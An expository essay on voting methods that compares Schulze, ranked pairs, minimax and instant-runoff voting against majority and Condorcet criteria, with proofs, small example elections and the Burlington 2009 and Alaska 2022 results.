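| Minimax | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| IRV | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Schulze and ranked pairs | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The fifteen-voter election accounts for all three of minimax's failures, because minimax elects a although nine voters rank a below b, c and d.

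### Why the two methods pass

Take any group whose members all beat everyone outside it, and let x be a member and y an outsider.

Under the Schulze method, if x is in the group and y is outside it, the direct link from x to y has a positive margin. Every path from y to x must at some point step from an outsider to a member. The outsider loses to that member, so the path has negative strength. Therefore P[x,y] > 0 > P[y,x], and x disqualifies y.

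Ranked pairs skips member x's victory over outsider y only if a chain of locked victories already leads from y to x. Such a chain would have to include an outsider's victory over a member, and there are none. The method therefore locks every member's victory over an outsider, and the whole group finishes above everyone else.

The proof depends only on who beats whom, so it holds however you break ties between equal margins. It also covers every such group, so it proves more than the Smith criterion requires. Both methods rank everyone in a solid coalition's group above the other candidates and put a Condorcet loser last.

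Schulze proves the slightly stronger result that his method's winners always belong to the Schwartz set, which can be smaller than the Smith set when some head-to-head contests are tied. With an odd number of strict rankings, no contest can tie, so the two sets are the same.

### What instant runoff guarantees

IRV passes the first three criteria because of how it transfers votes. A candidate with more than half of the first places wins at once. A solid majority coalition's ballots stay with its candidates as long as any of them survives, so the last one left holds all of the coalition's ballots and wins. A Condorcet loser cannot win because the last round is a head-to-head contest.

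McCune and Wilson point out that instant runoff's guarantee against electing a Condorcet loser can depend on how it treats ties for last place. Suppose 40 voters rank a first, 30 vote b > c > a and 30 vote c > b > a. If officials eliminate b and c together, a wins despite losing to each of them by 60 to 40. If they eliminate one of the two at random, the other beats a.

IRV fails the Condorcet winner criterion in the 100-voter election from the first section, so it also fails the Smith criterion. McCune and Wilson show that with three candidates, IRV misses a Condorcet winner exactly when that candidate has the fewest first-place votes. Otherwise the Condorcet winner reaches the final round and wins. When IRV misses the Condorcet winner in a three-candidate election, the candidate it elects still beats the third candidate and so comes second in the head-to-head order. With four or more candidates,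 the IRV winner may beat only its final-round opponent head-to-head.

IRV also fails monotonicity, which both of the other methods satisfy. Seventeen voters are enough to show it:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 6 | a > b > c |
| 5 | c > a > b |
| 4 | b > c > a |
| 2 | b > a > c |

Here a and b have six first places each and c has five. IRV eliminates c, whose ballots pass to a, and a beats b by 11 to 6. If the last two voters switch to a > b > c, the first places become 8 for a, 4 for b and 5 for c. IRV then eliminates b, whose ballots pass to c, and c beats a by 9 to 8. The extra support makes a lose because it comes from b, so a faces c in the final round instead of b. The Schulze method and ranked pairs elect a both times, because a's only defeat is by a single vote.

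### Burlington and Alaska

Two American elections are the standard examples of IRV failing to elect a Condorcet winner. In Burlington, Vermont, five candidates ran for mayor in 2009. When three were left, the Republican Kurt Wright had 3,294 votes, the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss had 2,981 and the Democrat Andy Montroll had 2,554. IRV eliminated Montroll, the Condorcet winner, and Kiss beat Wright. In Alaska's special election of August 2022, Peltola had 75,799 first-choice votes, Palin had 58,973 and Begich had 53,810, so IRV eliminated Begich, the Condorcet winner.

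*The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose* (Bristow-Johnson, 2023) compiles the head-to-head totals for Burlington from the city's ballot files. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) does the same for Alaska.

| Election | Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burlington 2009 | Montroll over Kiss | 4,064–3,476 | 588 |
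| | Montroll over Wright | 4,597–3,664 | 933 |
| | Kiss over Wright | 4,313–4,061 | 252 |
| Alaska, August 2022 | Begich over Peltola | 87,859–79,451 | 8,408 |
| | Begich over Palin | 101,217–63,618 | 37,599 |
| | Peltola over Palin | 91,266–86,026 | 5,240 |

Montroll and Begich were the Condorcet winners, so the Schulze method and ranked pairs would have elected both.

In each election, some voters got their last choice by ranking their favourite first. In Burlington, 1,510 voters ranked Wright first and preferred Montroll to Kiss. If 371 of them had put Montroll first, IRV would have eliminated Wright, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss. Bristow-Johnson calculates that Montroll would also have won if 587 of these voters and 154 who ranked only Wright had not voted. In Alaska, 34,049 voters ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last. If 2,582 of them had put Begich first, he would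 have won. He would also have won, by 81,859 to 79,451, if 6,000 of them had not voted.

Alaska also shows that monotonicity failures occur in real elections. If 6,000 voters who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451. If the 6,000 had come from the Palin voters who ranked Begich second, Begich would have lost their support in the final round and Peltola would still have won.

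The failure did not recur in Alaska's regular election that November, when Peltola was the Condorcet winner, according to *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023). Between the two elections, the share of Peltola's voters who ranked Begich above Palin fell from 62 to 42 per cent.

Burlington repealed IRV the year after the Kiss election. Bristow-Johnson would rather keep its rounds but change how candidates are eliminated. In his preferred version, bottom-two runoff, the two candidates with the fewest votes in each round face each other head-to-head, and the loser is eliminated. In Burlington, Montroll would have faced Kiss, then Wright, and beaten both. A Condorcet winner always wins such a contest, and so does the last remaining member of the Smith set, so bottom-two runoff satisfies all five criteria.

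### How often instant runoff misses

Failures like these are rare. Todd and Volić's data include 536 American elections with a Condorcet winner, and they discuss two in which IRV failed to elect that candidate, Burlington and Alaska. That would be a rate of 0.4 per cent, but their list may be incomplete. McCune and Wilson, who were looking for weak IRV winners in a similar collection, mention two more failures from 2021, one in a mayoral race in Hunters Hill, Australia, and the other in a multi-seat council election in Moab, Utah.

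The rate also depends on whether you count elections with a first-round majority, in which IRV cannot fail. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) gives IRV a failure rate of 1.1 per cent. This matches two failures in the 182 American contests from 2004 to 2022 in which Graham-Squire and McCune found no first-round majority. They report in ProMarket that three of these contests had a monotonicity failure, three had a spoiler, and in seven some voters would have done better to put a different candidate first. The last figure is probably the most relevant to voters, and it is under 4 per cent.

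Nicholas Stephanopoulos studied almost 200 foreign races and also found that IRV almost always elected the Condorcet winner, according to the abstract on Election Law Blog. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* covers about 4,000 elections, roughly half of them political, and concludes that the choice between IRV and a Condorcet method makes little practical difference.

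That conclusion may not carry over to other kinds of ranking. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) tested IRV on a more varied collection and found that it picked the Condorcet winner, when one existed, 94 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent of the time on rankings of cities. Similarly, in McCune and Wilson's simulations of political elections, IRV elects weak candidates much more often when the electorate splits into two distant camps. A centrist then has many second places but few firsts, so IRV tends to eliminate them.

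### The case for first choices

Some supporters of IRV do not regard these misses as mistakes. In *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems*, published by FairVote, a group that campaigns for IRV, Slatky mainly argues that a Condorcet winner may be the least disliked candidate without being the most liked. Suppose a liberal and a conservative each have between 40 and 50 per cent of the first places, and a moderate has the rest. If both camps rank the moderate second, the moderate always wins under a Condorcet rule, whatever the electorate thinks of moderates. Slatky adds that in Burlington, Montroll had only 29 per cent when three candidates were left, and that voters would have found it hard to accept a winner in last place. McCune and Wilson also doubt that an electorate would often tolerate such a winner.

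Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, instead count it as an advantage that Condorcet rules favour a compromise over two opposing extremes. Rankings cannot settle this disagreement because they do not record how much a voter likes each candidate. But Slatky's objection also applies to IRV. Kiss beat Wright only because 1,332 Montroll voters ranked Kiss second, and they too may merely have disliked him less than Wright. IRV counts such preferences in the final round but ignores them when deciding which candidates reach it.

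Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023), in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*, defend that difference in treatment. When comparing two candidates, they leave out the ballots of voters who prefer a third major candidate to both. A third candidate is major if IRV did not eliminate them before the lower-placed of the two. Palin is therefore major when you compare Peltola with Begich, so ballots ranking Palin first do not count, and Peltola leads by 75,799 to 53,810. Begich is minor when you compare Peltola with Palin, so every ballot counts.

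Hyman and colleagues call this the core support criterion and prove that IRV is the only rule that satisfies it. Whoever finishes last must have the fewest first places, and IRV eliminates that candidate first. The same argument then applies to the remaining candidates. Because the criterion is equivalent to IRV, it cannot be an independent reason to use IRV. Their independent reason is freedom of association. A party may keep outsiders from choosing its nominee, and they argue that Democrats likewise should not decide between two Republicans.

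The analogy works less well in a general election, where the winner will represent everyone. In Burlington, it would mean that Republicans should have no say in whether a Democrat or a Progressive becomes their mayor. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on the political context, which ballots do not show. They also accept the monotonicity failure as a consequence, because a candidate who gains enough votes to become major deprives their supporters of influence over contests between the other candidates.

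Another common argument for IRV is that burying a strong rival can help your favourite under a Condorcet rule but not under IRV.

With defeats measured by margins, this would not have worked in either election. If Kiss's supporters had buried Montroll below Wright, Wright would have beaten Montroll, completing a cycle. But Kiss lost to Montroll by 588 votes, more than the 252 by which Wright lost to Kiss, so Kiss could not have won. If enough of his supporters had tried it, they would have elected Wright. In Alaska, Peltola lost to Begich by 8,408 votes and beat Palin by only 5,240, so burying Begich could have elected Palin but not Peltola.

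This protection depends on measuring defeats by margins, because many voters in both elections left candidates unranked. If defeats are measured by winning votes instead, Kiss's victory over Wright (4,313) is stronger than his loss to Montroll (4,064), and Peltola's victory over Palin (91,266) is stronger than her loss to Begich (87,859), so burying would have worked in both elections.

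## When do they overrule a majority on ballots with ties?

The proofs in the last section rely on the fact that x beats y if more than half of the voters rank x above y. This is still true when voters may rank candidates equally, but x can then also beat y without a majority, which is impossible with strict rankings. A candidate only needs more supporters than opponents, so b can beat a by 49 to 4 while the other 47 voters rank them equally.

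A Condorcet winner may therefore beat a rival even though fewer than half of the voters prefer the winner. This happened in both of the standard American examples, because some voters did not rank every candidate and the ones they left out counted as tied. In Alaska, Begich beat Peltola with 87,859 votes out of about 188,600 ballots, or 47 per cent. In Burlington, Montroll beat Kiss with 4,064 of the 8,829 ballots still counted when three candidates were left, or 46 per cent.

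When ballots allow ties, "majority" can mean either more voters for than against, or more than half of all voters. Among 100 voters, 49 against 4 and 70 against 25 both give a margin of 45, but only 70 is more than half of the voters.

### Three ways to respect a majority's top choices

A tied ballot can have several top candidates, so voters who agree on one of them may disagree about the others. Delemazure and Peters (2024), in *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences*, therefore distinguish three versions of the rule that a majority's first choice wins:

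1. Respect for unanimous majorities: if more than half of the voters have exactly the same set of top candidates, the winner comes from that set.
2. Respect for cohesive majorities: if more than half of the voters all rank some one candidate top, alone or tied, then at least one of those voters must rank the winner top.
3. Selecting a majority alternative: if more than half of the voters rank some candidate top, then more than half must rank the winner top.

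Each version implies the one above it. If more than half of the voters rank the winner top, every cohesive majority includes at least one of them, because any two groups that each contain more than half of the voters overlap. If every member of a majority has the same top set, a winner whom one of them ranks top belongs to that set.

Selecting a majority alternative sounds the most natural, but Delemazure and Peters reject it as too strong. Their counterexample is a case in which 49 per cent of the voters prefer b to a and only 4 per cent prefer a to b. The following 100 ballots fit that description. Braces mark candidates whom a voter ranks equally:

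| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 47 | {a, b} > {c, d} |
| 4 | a > b > {c, d} |
| 25 | c > b > {a, d} |
| 24 | d > b > {a, c} |

Here 51 voters rank a top, 47 rank b top, 25 rank c top and 24 rank d top. Only a is a majority alternative, so a rule that always selects a majority alternative would have to elect a. But b beats a by 49 to 4, c by 75 to 25 and d by 76 to 24. Electing a instead of b would please four voters and disappoint 49, while the other 47 are indifferent. Since b is the Condorcet winner, the example also shows that no Condorcet extension can always select a majority alternative.

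Respect for cohesive majorities allows b to win because 47 of the 51 voters who rank a top also rank b top. Delemazure and Peters explain the idea as a default claim. The axiom rules x out if more than half of the voters all rank a top and none of them ranks x top. If n/2 + t of the n voters rank a top and fewer than t of them also rank x top, the rest still form such a majority. So x can win only if at least t of them also rank x top, which leaves too few others to form a majority. In the example, t is 1 and 47 of these voters rank b top.

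Even when ballots contain ties, the Schulze method and ranked pairs both elect someone from a set of candidates if more than half of the voters strictly prefer every member of the set to every outsider. Every member then beats every outsider, and the last section's proof that both methods elect a member in that case also works for ballots with ties. Schulze proves the result for his method on tied ballots, requiring only that every victory count as stronger than every tie and every tie as stronger than every defeat.

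Electing a Condorcet winner never conflicts with a cohesive majority either. If a majority all ranked a top and none of them ranked the Condorcet winner top, they would all prefer a to the Condorcet winner, so a would beat it, which is impossible. A Condorcet extension can therefore break this axiom only when there is no Condorcet winner. Some Condorcet extensions never break it, such as the rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses Approval-IRV, which respects cohesive majorities.

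### Why margins are not enough

Delemazure and Peters prove, as their Proposition 3.4, that no rule whose result depends only on the margins respects cohesive majorities. Five ballots are enough to show it:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 2 | {a, b} > c |
| 1 | a > c > b |
| 2 | c > b > a |

Here a beats c by 3 to 2, c beats b by 3 to 2, and b beats a by 2 to 1, with two voters indifferent. All three margins are 1. The first three voters rank a top, and none of them ranks c top, so the axiom rules out c.

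Now rename the candidates by moving each one a step along the cycle, so that a becomes c, c becomes b and b becomes a. Then do it again. This gives three elections:

| | Original | Renamed once | Renamed twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 voters | {a, b} > c | {a, c} > b | {b, c} > a |
| 1 voter | a > c > b | c > b > a | b > a > c |
| 2 voters | c > b > a | b > a > c | a > c > b |
| Candidate the majority agrees on | a | c | b |
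| Candidate the axiom rules out | c | b | a |

In all three elections, a beats c, c beats b and b beats a, each by 1. A margin-based rule must therefore give the same result in all three. But the axiom rules out c in the original election, b after one renaming and a after two, so no candidate can win all three.

The proof does not rely on Condorcet winners or on the rule treating candidates alike. It also covers the margin versions of minimax, Split Cycle and the Kemeny order. It still works with more candidates, because you can rank the extra ones last on every ballot, and with more voters, because you can copy every ballot a thousand times.

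Replacing the two {a, b} > c ballots with one a > b > c and one b > a > c changes no margin, because the two new ballots cancel out in the contest between a and b. But only two of the five voters now rank a top, so the majority for a has disappeared. A margin-based rule therefore treats the two elections the same, even though three voters agree on a in the first and no majority agrees on anyone in the second.

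The new a > b > c ballot is the reverse of c > b > a, so removing one of each from the five ballots doesn't change any margin. This leaves b > a > c, a > c > b and c > b > a, which is the three-voter cycle from the first section with b and c swapped.

*Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) calls the principle behind this last step neutral reversal, meaning that adding a strict ranking and its reverse should not change the result. Every margin-based rule obeys it. The argument for it is that two voters who disagree about everything balance each other out. Ding and colleagues concede that such a pair could also be seen as favouring the candidates in the middle over the polarising ones at either end. But the earlier step has already harmed cohesive majorities by making two voters who accept both a and b indistinguishable from two voters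 who disagree about them.

### An outright failure with nine voters

With five ballots the Schulze method declares a three-way tie, and so does ranked pairs if it elects everyone who wins under some tie-break. You might excuse that, since a lucky draw could still elect a or b. With nine ballots the failure no longer depends on luck:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 3 | {a, b} > c |
| 2 | a > c > b |
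| 4 | c > b > a |

| Victory | Votes | Indifferent | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| c over b | 6–3 | 0 | 3 |
| b over a | 4–2 | 3 | 2 |
| a over c | 5–4 | 0 | 1 |

Both methods elect c because its defeat is the narrowest. Yet five of the nine voters rank a top and c below it, and both methods put a last. Ranked pairs locks c over b and b over a, then skips a over c. Under the Schulze method, the path from b to a has strength 2 and the path back through c has strength 1, so b ranks above a.

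The three voters who tie a and b cause this. They count for a against c but not against b, so b beats a with only four votes out of nine. If two of them had ranked a above b, a would have tied b 4 to 4 and won with no defeats.

Whether it is wrong to elect c depends on how we count the three voters who are indifferent between a and b. If c wins, five voters would rather have a, and four prefer c. If a wins, four would rather have b, two prefer a, and the other three are indifferent. Electing a is worse by margins, because it overrules a net two voters rather than one, but electing c leaves more voters preferring the other candidate, five rather than four. Margins treat the indifferent voters as if they were absent from the contest between a and b. Someone who cares about absolute majorities will say that they were present and did not object to a.

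The 49-to-4 example does not settle this, because both ways of counting favour b there. The strategic argument for the axiom is stronger. Delemazure and Peters connect it to a criterion that Ossipoff published in 2000, which says that if a majority strictly prefers a to c, it should be able to make sure that c loses by voting sincerely. A sincere ballot may add ties but may not reverse any preference. Under a rule that respects cohesive majorities, the majority can always do this by having each member rank every candidate they prefer to c as tied for top. All of them then rank a top, and none of them ranks c top.

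Under margins, the five voters in the nine-ballot election have no such option. The three who tie a and b are already voting that way. The best sincere vote for the other two is to tie b and c below a, which cuts c's victory over b to 4 to 3 and makes the election a tie between b and c. No combination of sincere ballots from the five makes c lose outright, so some of them have to vote insincerely to be sure of stopping c. For example, if the two a > c > b voters put b above c, b beats both of the others and wins.

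The axiom has a weakness too, because it counts a majority out of all the ballots. Suppose a tenth voter hands in a blank ballot, which ranks all three candidates equally. Schulze points out that such a ballot cannot change the result of his method, so c still wins. But five voters out of ten are not a majority, and the only group of six that ranks a top includes the blank ballot, which also ranks c top. The axiom then permits c to win, although the other nine ballots are unchanged.

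### How large a majority can they overrule?

With three candidates, there is a limit to how large a majority either method can overrule. Suppose s of the n voters rank a at the top and c below it, but c wins under one of the methods. Then a beats c by at least s − (n − s) = 2s − n. So c can win only if it is in a cycle in which c beats b and b beats a, each by at least a's margin over c.

Divide the majority into x voters who rank a alone on top and t voters who tie a with b, so that x + t = s. Only the n − s voters outside the majority can prefer b to a, and the x voters all prefer a to b. The t voters prefer b to c, and everyone else may prefer c to b. So:

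margin of b over a ≤ (n − s) − x

margin of c over b ≤ (n − s) + x − t

Doubling the top line and adding the bottom one gives 3(n − s) − x − t, which equals 3n − 4s. Both margins must be at least 2s − n, so this sum must be at least 3(2s − n). Therefore 6s − 3n ≤ 3n − 4s, which gives s ≤ 0.6n.

So with three candidates, neither method can overrule a cohesive majority of more than 60 per cent. The five-ballot election is exactly at this limit, which is why all its margins are equal. With four candidates, the same reasoning gives a limit of seven elevenths, or about 64 per cent. The limit never exceeds two thirds, however many candidates there are, because whoever beats a in the cycle has at most n − s supporters in that contest. This victory must be at least as strong as a's victory over c, which means n − s ≥ 2s − n, so s ≤ 2n/3.

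There is no comparable protection in the number of tied ballots, because a close election needs very few. Take 100 voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 43 | a > b > c |
| 3 | a > c > b |
| 5 | {a, b} > c |
| 49 | c > b > a |

Now a beats c by 51 to 49, b beats a by 49 to 46, and c beats b by 52 to 48. The margins are 2, 3 and 4, so c has the narrowest defeat and wins under both methods, although 51 voters rank a first, alone or tied, and c below it. For c to win outright, b must beat a by more than a's margin of 2 over c. Only 49 voters can prefer b to a, so at most 46 can prefer a to b. At least five of the 51 must therefore rank a and b tied for first.

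Suppose the five voters really prefer a to b, but rank them equally to keep c from winning. Green-Armytage's *Voting methods* calls this tactic compromising-compression, which means insincerely giving two candidates the same rank to make a less-preferred candidate less likely to win. Here the tactic elects c. Had the five voted a > b > c, a would have had 51 first places and won.

### Incomplete ballots and the last choice of a majority

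Ballots with ties at the top are unusual in public elections, where the rules normally allow only one candidate in each rank. Delemazure and Peters went through the ballots from San Francisco's 2019 mayoral election and found that 899 of 206,117, or 0.4 per cent, could be read as rankings with a tie. In Scotland's 2017 local elections, officials rejected 1.6 per cent of ballots for having more than one top choice. Ties at the bottom are much more common, since every voter who leaves two or more candidates unranked creates one. To see what they do, reverse all the ballots in the nine-voter election:

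| Voters | Ballot | What the voter has to write down |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | c > {a, b} | c |
| 2 | b > c > a | b, c |
| 4 | a > b > c | a, b |

Every victory changes direction and keeps its margin. Now b beats c by 6 to 3, a beats b by 4 to 2, and c beats a by 5 to 4. Both methods elect a because its defeat is the narrowest, even though five of the nine voters rank a below c and either last or tied for last.

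This breaks Stephen Eppley's minimal defense criterion. Electowiki, an online encyclopedia of voting methods, gives two versions in its article *Minimal Defense criterion*. The version that refers only to the ballots requires x to lose whenever more than half of the voters place y ahead of x and nobody behind x. Here y is c and x is a. The criterion is meant to let a majority block a candidate by leaving that candidate off their ballots, without any of them having to move c above someone they like better.

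Eppley's other version says that if more than half of the voters prefer y to x, they must have some way of voting that keeps x from winning without requiring any of them to rank y equal to or above a candidate they like better. Both methods satisfy the literal wording, even with margins, because the majority can rank every other candidate above x. Then x is alone in last place on more than half of the ballots, so it loses to every other candidate and cannot win. In the nine-voter example, the three voters who ranked only c would have to add b, and then b would win. Electowiki rules out this reading. A method fails if the majority has to rank x strictly below every other candidate, and voters must be free to leave some candidates unranked.

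Under margins, leaving your least favourite candidate unranked may not stop them from winning, but ranking every other candidate above them will if more than half of the voters do the same. This takes more effort when there are many candidates, and voters have to rank people they know nothing about, though they can rank them equally with each other.

This failure can also occur with few incomplete ballots. Reversing the ballots in the close 100-voter election gives 49 of a > b > c, 43 of c > b > a, 3 of b > c > a and 5 that rank only c. Both methods elect a by the same arithmetic, although 51 voters rank c above a and rank nobody below a. If the five voters had ranked b second, a would have been alone in last place on 51 ballots and could not have won.

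With more incomplete ballots, the failure can occur in an election that looks ordinary. Suppose 46 voters rank only a, 34 vote c > b, and 20 rank only b. Then b beats a by 54 to 46, a beats c by 46 to 34, and c beats b by 34 to 20. The margins are 8, 12 and 14, so a wins under both methods, although 54 voters rank b and leave a off the ballot. Instant runoff also elects a. It eliminates b first, the 20 ballots that rank only b have no further choices, and a beats c by 46 to 34. Since instant runoff fails the criterion here too, the criterion is not a reason to replace these methods with it.

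Both methods can overrule a cohesive majority only if some ballots have ties at the top. If the only ties are at the bottom, every voter who ranks anyone has a single top candidate, so a cohesive majority is a majority that ranks the same candidate first. That candidate is the Condorcet winner, and both methods elect them. Violating the minimal defense criterion requires ballots that leave two or more candidates tied for last. If voters may tie their favourites but always rank the rest, a majority that ranks a above nobody puts a alone in last place. Then a is the Condorcet loser, and neither method can elect a.

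Both kinds of failure also require a majority cycle, which is rare in public elections. Breaking the minimal defense criterion further requires that more than half of all voters prefer one particular candidate to the winner and leave the winner in last place. Online polls are more at risk because they lack a Condorcet winner much more often. Clubs and committees are at risk of both failures if they use the ballot that Schulze proposes, which lets voters give several candidates the same rank and leave others out.

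### Which rules the theorem covers

Proposition 3.4 states that no "C2" rule respects cohesive majorities, and this wording can mislead. The label comes from Peter Fishburn, who in 1977 sorted voting rules by how much information they need from the ballots. A C1 rule depends only on who beats whom in pairwise contests, while a C2 rule also depends on the number of voters on each side.

Whether those numbers are supports or margins matters only when ballots contain ties. Ding and colleagues note that Fishburn was writing about strict rankings, so his definition does not settle how to extend the term C2 to ballots with ties. They use C2 for any rule that depends only on the supports N[a,b] and N[b,a], and "margin-based" for the narrower class of rules that depend only on the differences between them. Other authors have called the narrower class "pairwise" or "C1.5".

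One of their examples is a rule that is C2 but not margin-based. It elects every candidate whom no other candidate dominates, where x dominates y if at least one voter prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x. The rule is C2 because the supports determine which candidates dominate others. It is not margin-based because a margin of 2 can come from 2 votes to 0, where one candidate dominates the other, or from 4 votes to 2, where neither does.

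Schulze uses the wider sense when he calls his own method C2. He requires only that the strength of a link from a to b depend in some way on N[a,b] and N[b,a]. Delemazure and Peters use the narrower sense, since their proposition defines a C2 rule as one that depends only on the margins. Under Schulze's definition, their proposition would appear to show that every version of his method fails the axiom. Their remark that all standard Condorcet extensions fail the axiom, which they derive from the proposition, can be misread in the same way.

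The proof does not work for the wider class because the three elections have the same margins but different supports. In the original election, only two voters support the victory of b over a, while three support each of the other victories. After one renaming, the victory with two supporters is a over c, and after two it is c over b. A rule that uses the supports can therefore elect a different candidate in each election without inconsistency. When defeats are measured by winning votes, the Schulze method and ranked pairs both use the supports, so the theorem does not apply to them.

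## Does counting winning votes instead of margins cure the failure?

Yes, neither the Schulze method nor ranked pairs can overrule a cohesive majority if it measures a victory by the number of voters on the winning side. Counting winning votes also helps a majority block a candidate by leaving them off its ballots. But it causes other problems, mostly in elections where many voters rank only one or two candidates.

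### Four ways to measure a victory

Suppose x beats y. Schulze defines four measures of how strong that victory is:

- The margin is N[x,y] − N[y,x].
- Winning votes is N[x,y]. If two victories have the same number, the one with fewer opponents is stronger.
- Losing votes is N[y,x], and a smaller number means a stronger victory. If two victories have the same number, the one with more supporters is stronger.
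- The ratio is N[x,y] divided by N[y,x].

Electowiki's *Defeat strength* also lists relative margins, which divide the margin by the number of voters who prefer one of the two candidates to the other. This orders victories the same way as the ratio does, unless a victory is unopposed. All of these measures rank any victory above a tie and any tie above a defeat.

When voters submit strict rankings, the four measures put the victories in the same order. The two sides of every contest add up to n, so a victory with more supporters has fewer opponents.

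The measures differ in how they count voters who rank x and y equally. You can write each measure as the number of voters who prefer x plus some share of the tied voters. Winning votes counts none of the tied voters for x, losing votes counts all of them, and margins count half, because adding half a vote to each side for every tied voter leaves the margin unchanged and makes the two sides add up to n. The ratio divides the tied voters in the same proportion as the voters who have a preference. Schulze does something similar in his extension of the method to elections with several winners. If the other voters prefer a to b by 56 to 44, he replaces an indifferent voter with 0.56 of a voter for a and 0.44 for b.

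In the nine-voter election from the last section, three voters rank {a, b} > c, two rank a > c > b, and four rank c > b > a. Only the contest between a and b has tied voters. Four voters prefer b, two prefer a, and three rank them equally. Here are the strengths with the tied voters shared out:

| Measure | Share of tied voters for b over a | c over b | a over c | b over a | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
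| Winning votes | none | 6 | 5 | 4 | a |
| Margin | half | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | c |
| Ratio | two thirds | 6 | 5 | 6 | c |
| Losing votes | all | 6 | 5 | 7 | c |

Under both methods, the candidate with the weakest defeat wins the cycle. The victory of b over a is the weakest only when strength is measured by winning votes, so only that measure elects a, whom five of the nine voters rank top. The other three measures elect c, whom all five of those voters rank below a.

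### Why winning votes protect a majority

The result for nine voters follows from a general fact. If more voters prefer a to x than prefer any one rival to a, then x cannot win under either method when you count winning votes. In symbols, the condition is that N[a,x] > N[y,a] for every candidate y other than a.

In the Schulze method, any path from x to a ends with a link from some candidate y to a. If y does not beat a, that link is weaker than any victory. If y beats a, the link has strength N[y,a], which is smaller than N[a,x]. So every path from x to a is weaker than the direct link from a to x, and a disqualifies x.

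Ranked pairs skips a's victory over x only if a chain of locked victories already leads from x to a. Such a chain must end with a victory over a. But every victory over a has fewer winning votes than a's victory over x, so ranked pairs has not considered any of them yet. Ranked pairs therefore locks a over x, and x cannot finish first.

Suppose that s of the n voters, more than half, all rank a at the top, and that none of them ranks x there. All s prefer a to x. None of them prefers anyone to a, so at most n − s voters, fewer than s, prefer any given rival to a. By the general fact, x cannot win. So both methods respect cohesive majorities when they count winning votes, however the other voters vote and however you break ties. The same argument works for minimax, because x's worst defeat has at least s winning votes and a's has at most n − s.

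The proof fails for margins because a majority of 51 to 49 has a margin of only 2. A rival with 49 supporters can beat candidate a by much more than 2 if most of the majority ranks the two equally.

Winning votes also gives slightly more protection than the axiom requires. If someone adds a blank ballot to the nine-voter election, the axiom permits c to win, but a still wins because the supports do not change. In general, the s voters only need to be more than half of those who cast nonblank ballots.

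Could a compromise between the measures work, such as giving the winner a tenth of each tied voter? In the nine-voter election, any share up to a third still elects a. But no fixed share above zero works in every election. Take 2k + 1 voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| t | {a, b} > c |
| k + 1 − t | a > c > b |
| k | c > b > a |

Suppose that, of 2k + 1 voters, t tie a and b above c, k + 1 − t rank a first, c second and b third, and k rank c first, b second and a third. The first two groups form a majority of k + 1 voters who rank a top and c below it, so a beats c with strength k + 1. The victory of c over b has strength 2k + 1 − t. If each tied voter counts as a share q of a vote for the winner, b beats a with strength k + qt. When qt is more than 1 and t is less than k, a's victory over c is the weakest of the three and c wins. The nine-voter election is the case k = 4 and t = 3.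 If q is one hundredth, 205 voters are enough, with t = 101 and k = 102. Of all the measures that count a tied voter as a fixed share of a vote, only winning votes, where q is 0, respects every cohesive majority.

### Blocking a candidate by leaving them off the ballot

The argument also works in the other direction. Suppose more voters prefer y to x than prefer x to any one candidate. Every path from x then begins with a link weaker than the direct link from y to x, so y disqualifies x under the Schulze method. Ranked pairs likewise locks y's victory over x, because any chain from x to y would have to begin with a weaker victory.

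This gives the minimal defense criterion. If more than half of the voters rank y above x and nobody below x, fewer than half can prefer x to anyone, so x cannot win. The last section's election had 46 ballots for a alone, 34 for c > b and 20 for b alone. With margins, a won although 54 voters had left a off their ballots. With winning votes, b's victory over a has strength 54, a's victory over c has 46, and c's victory over b has 34, so both methods elect b.

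Winning votes also satisfies the plurality criterion proposed by the mathematician Douglas Woodall. Under this criterion, a candidate must not win if some rival has more first places than the candidate has ballots that rank them at all. Margins can violate it with 30 voters, of whom 11 vote a > b, 7 rank only b, and 12 rank only c:

| Victory | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| b over c | 18–12 | 6 |
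| a over b | 11–7 | 4 |
| c over a | 12–11 | 1 |

Under margins a wins, although only 11 voters rank a and 12 voters rank c first. Under winning votes a's victory over b is the weakest, so b wins. (Instant runoff eliminates b and elects c, so this small election has three winners under three rules.)

Winning votes never violates the criterion. Suppose more ballots put c alone in first place than rank a at all. Everyone who puts c alone in first place prefers c to a, and only voters who rank a can prefer a to anyone. So more voters prefer c to a than prefer a to any other candidate, which means a cannot win.

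A supporter of margins can respond to this violation by pointing out that a is the closest of the three to being the Condorcet winner: a would need two more ballots that rank it alone, b would need five, and c would need seven. The criterion treats leaving a candidate off the ballot as a rejection. If the 19 voters who did not rank a had never heard of a, electing a would be less strange, but it would still be hard to explain to the 12 voters who ranked c first.

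### An answer to an open question

Delemazure (2025), in *Expressive Ballots for Voting Systems and Political Analysis*, repeats the proposition that no margin-based rule respects cohesive majorities, and calls margins the natural way to extend these rules to tied ballots. With winning votes, the Schulze method, ranked pairs and minimax all respect cohesive majorities.

This bears on an open question from Delemazure and Peters. They study rules that eliminate the lowest-scoring candidate in each round, and prove that with four or more candidates, Approval-IRV is the only such rule that both respects cohesive majorities and is independent of clones. They ask whether any natural rule outside this family also does both.

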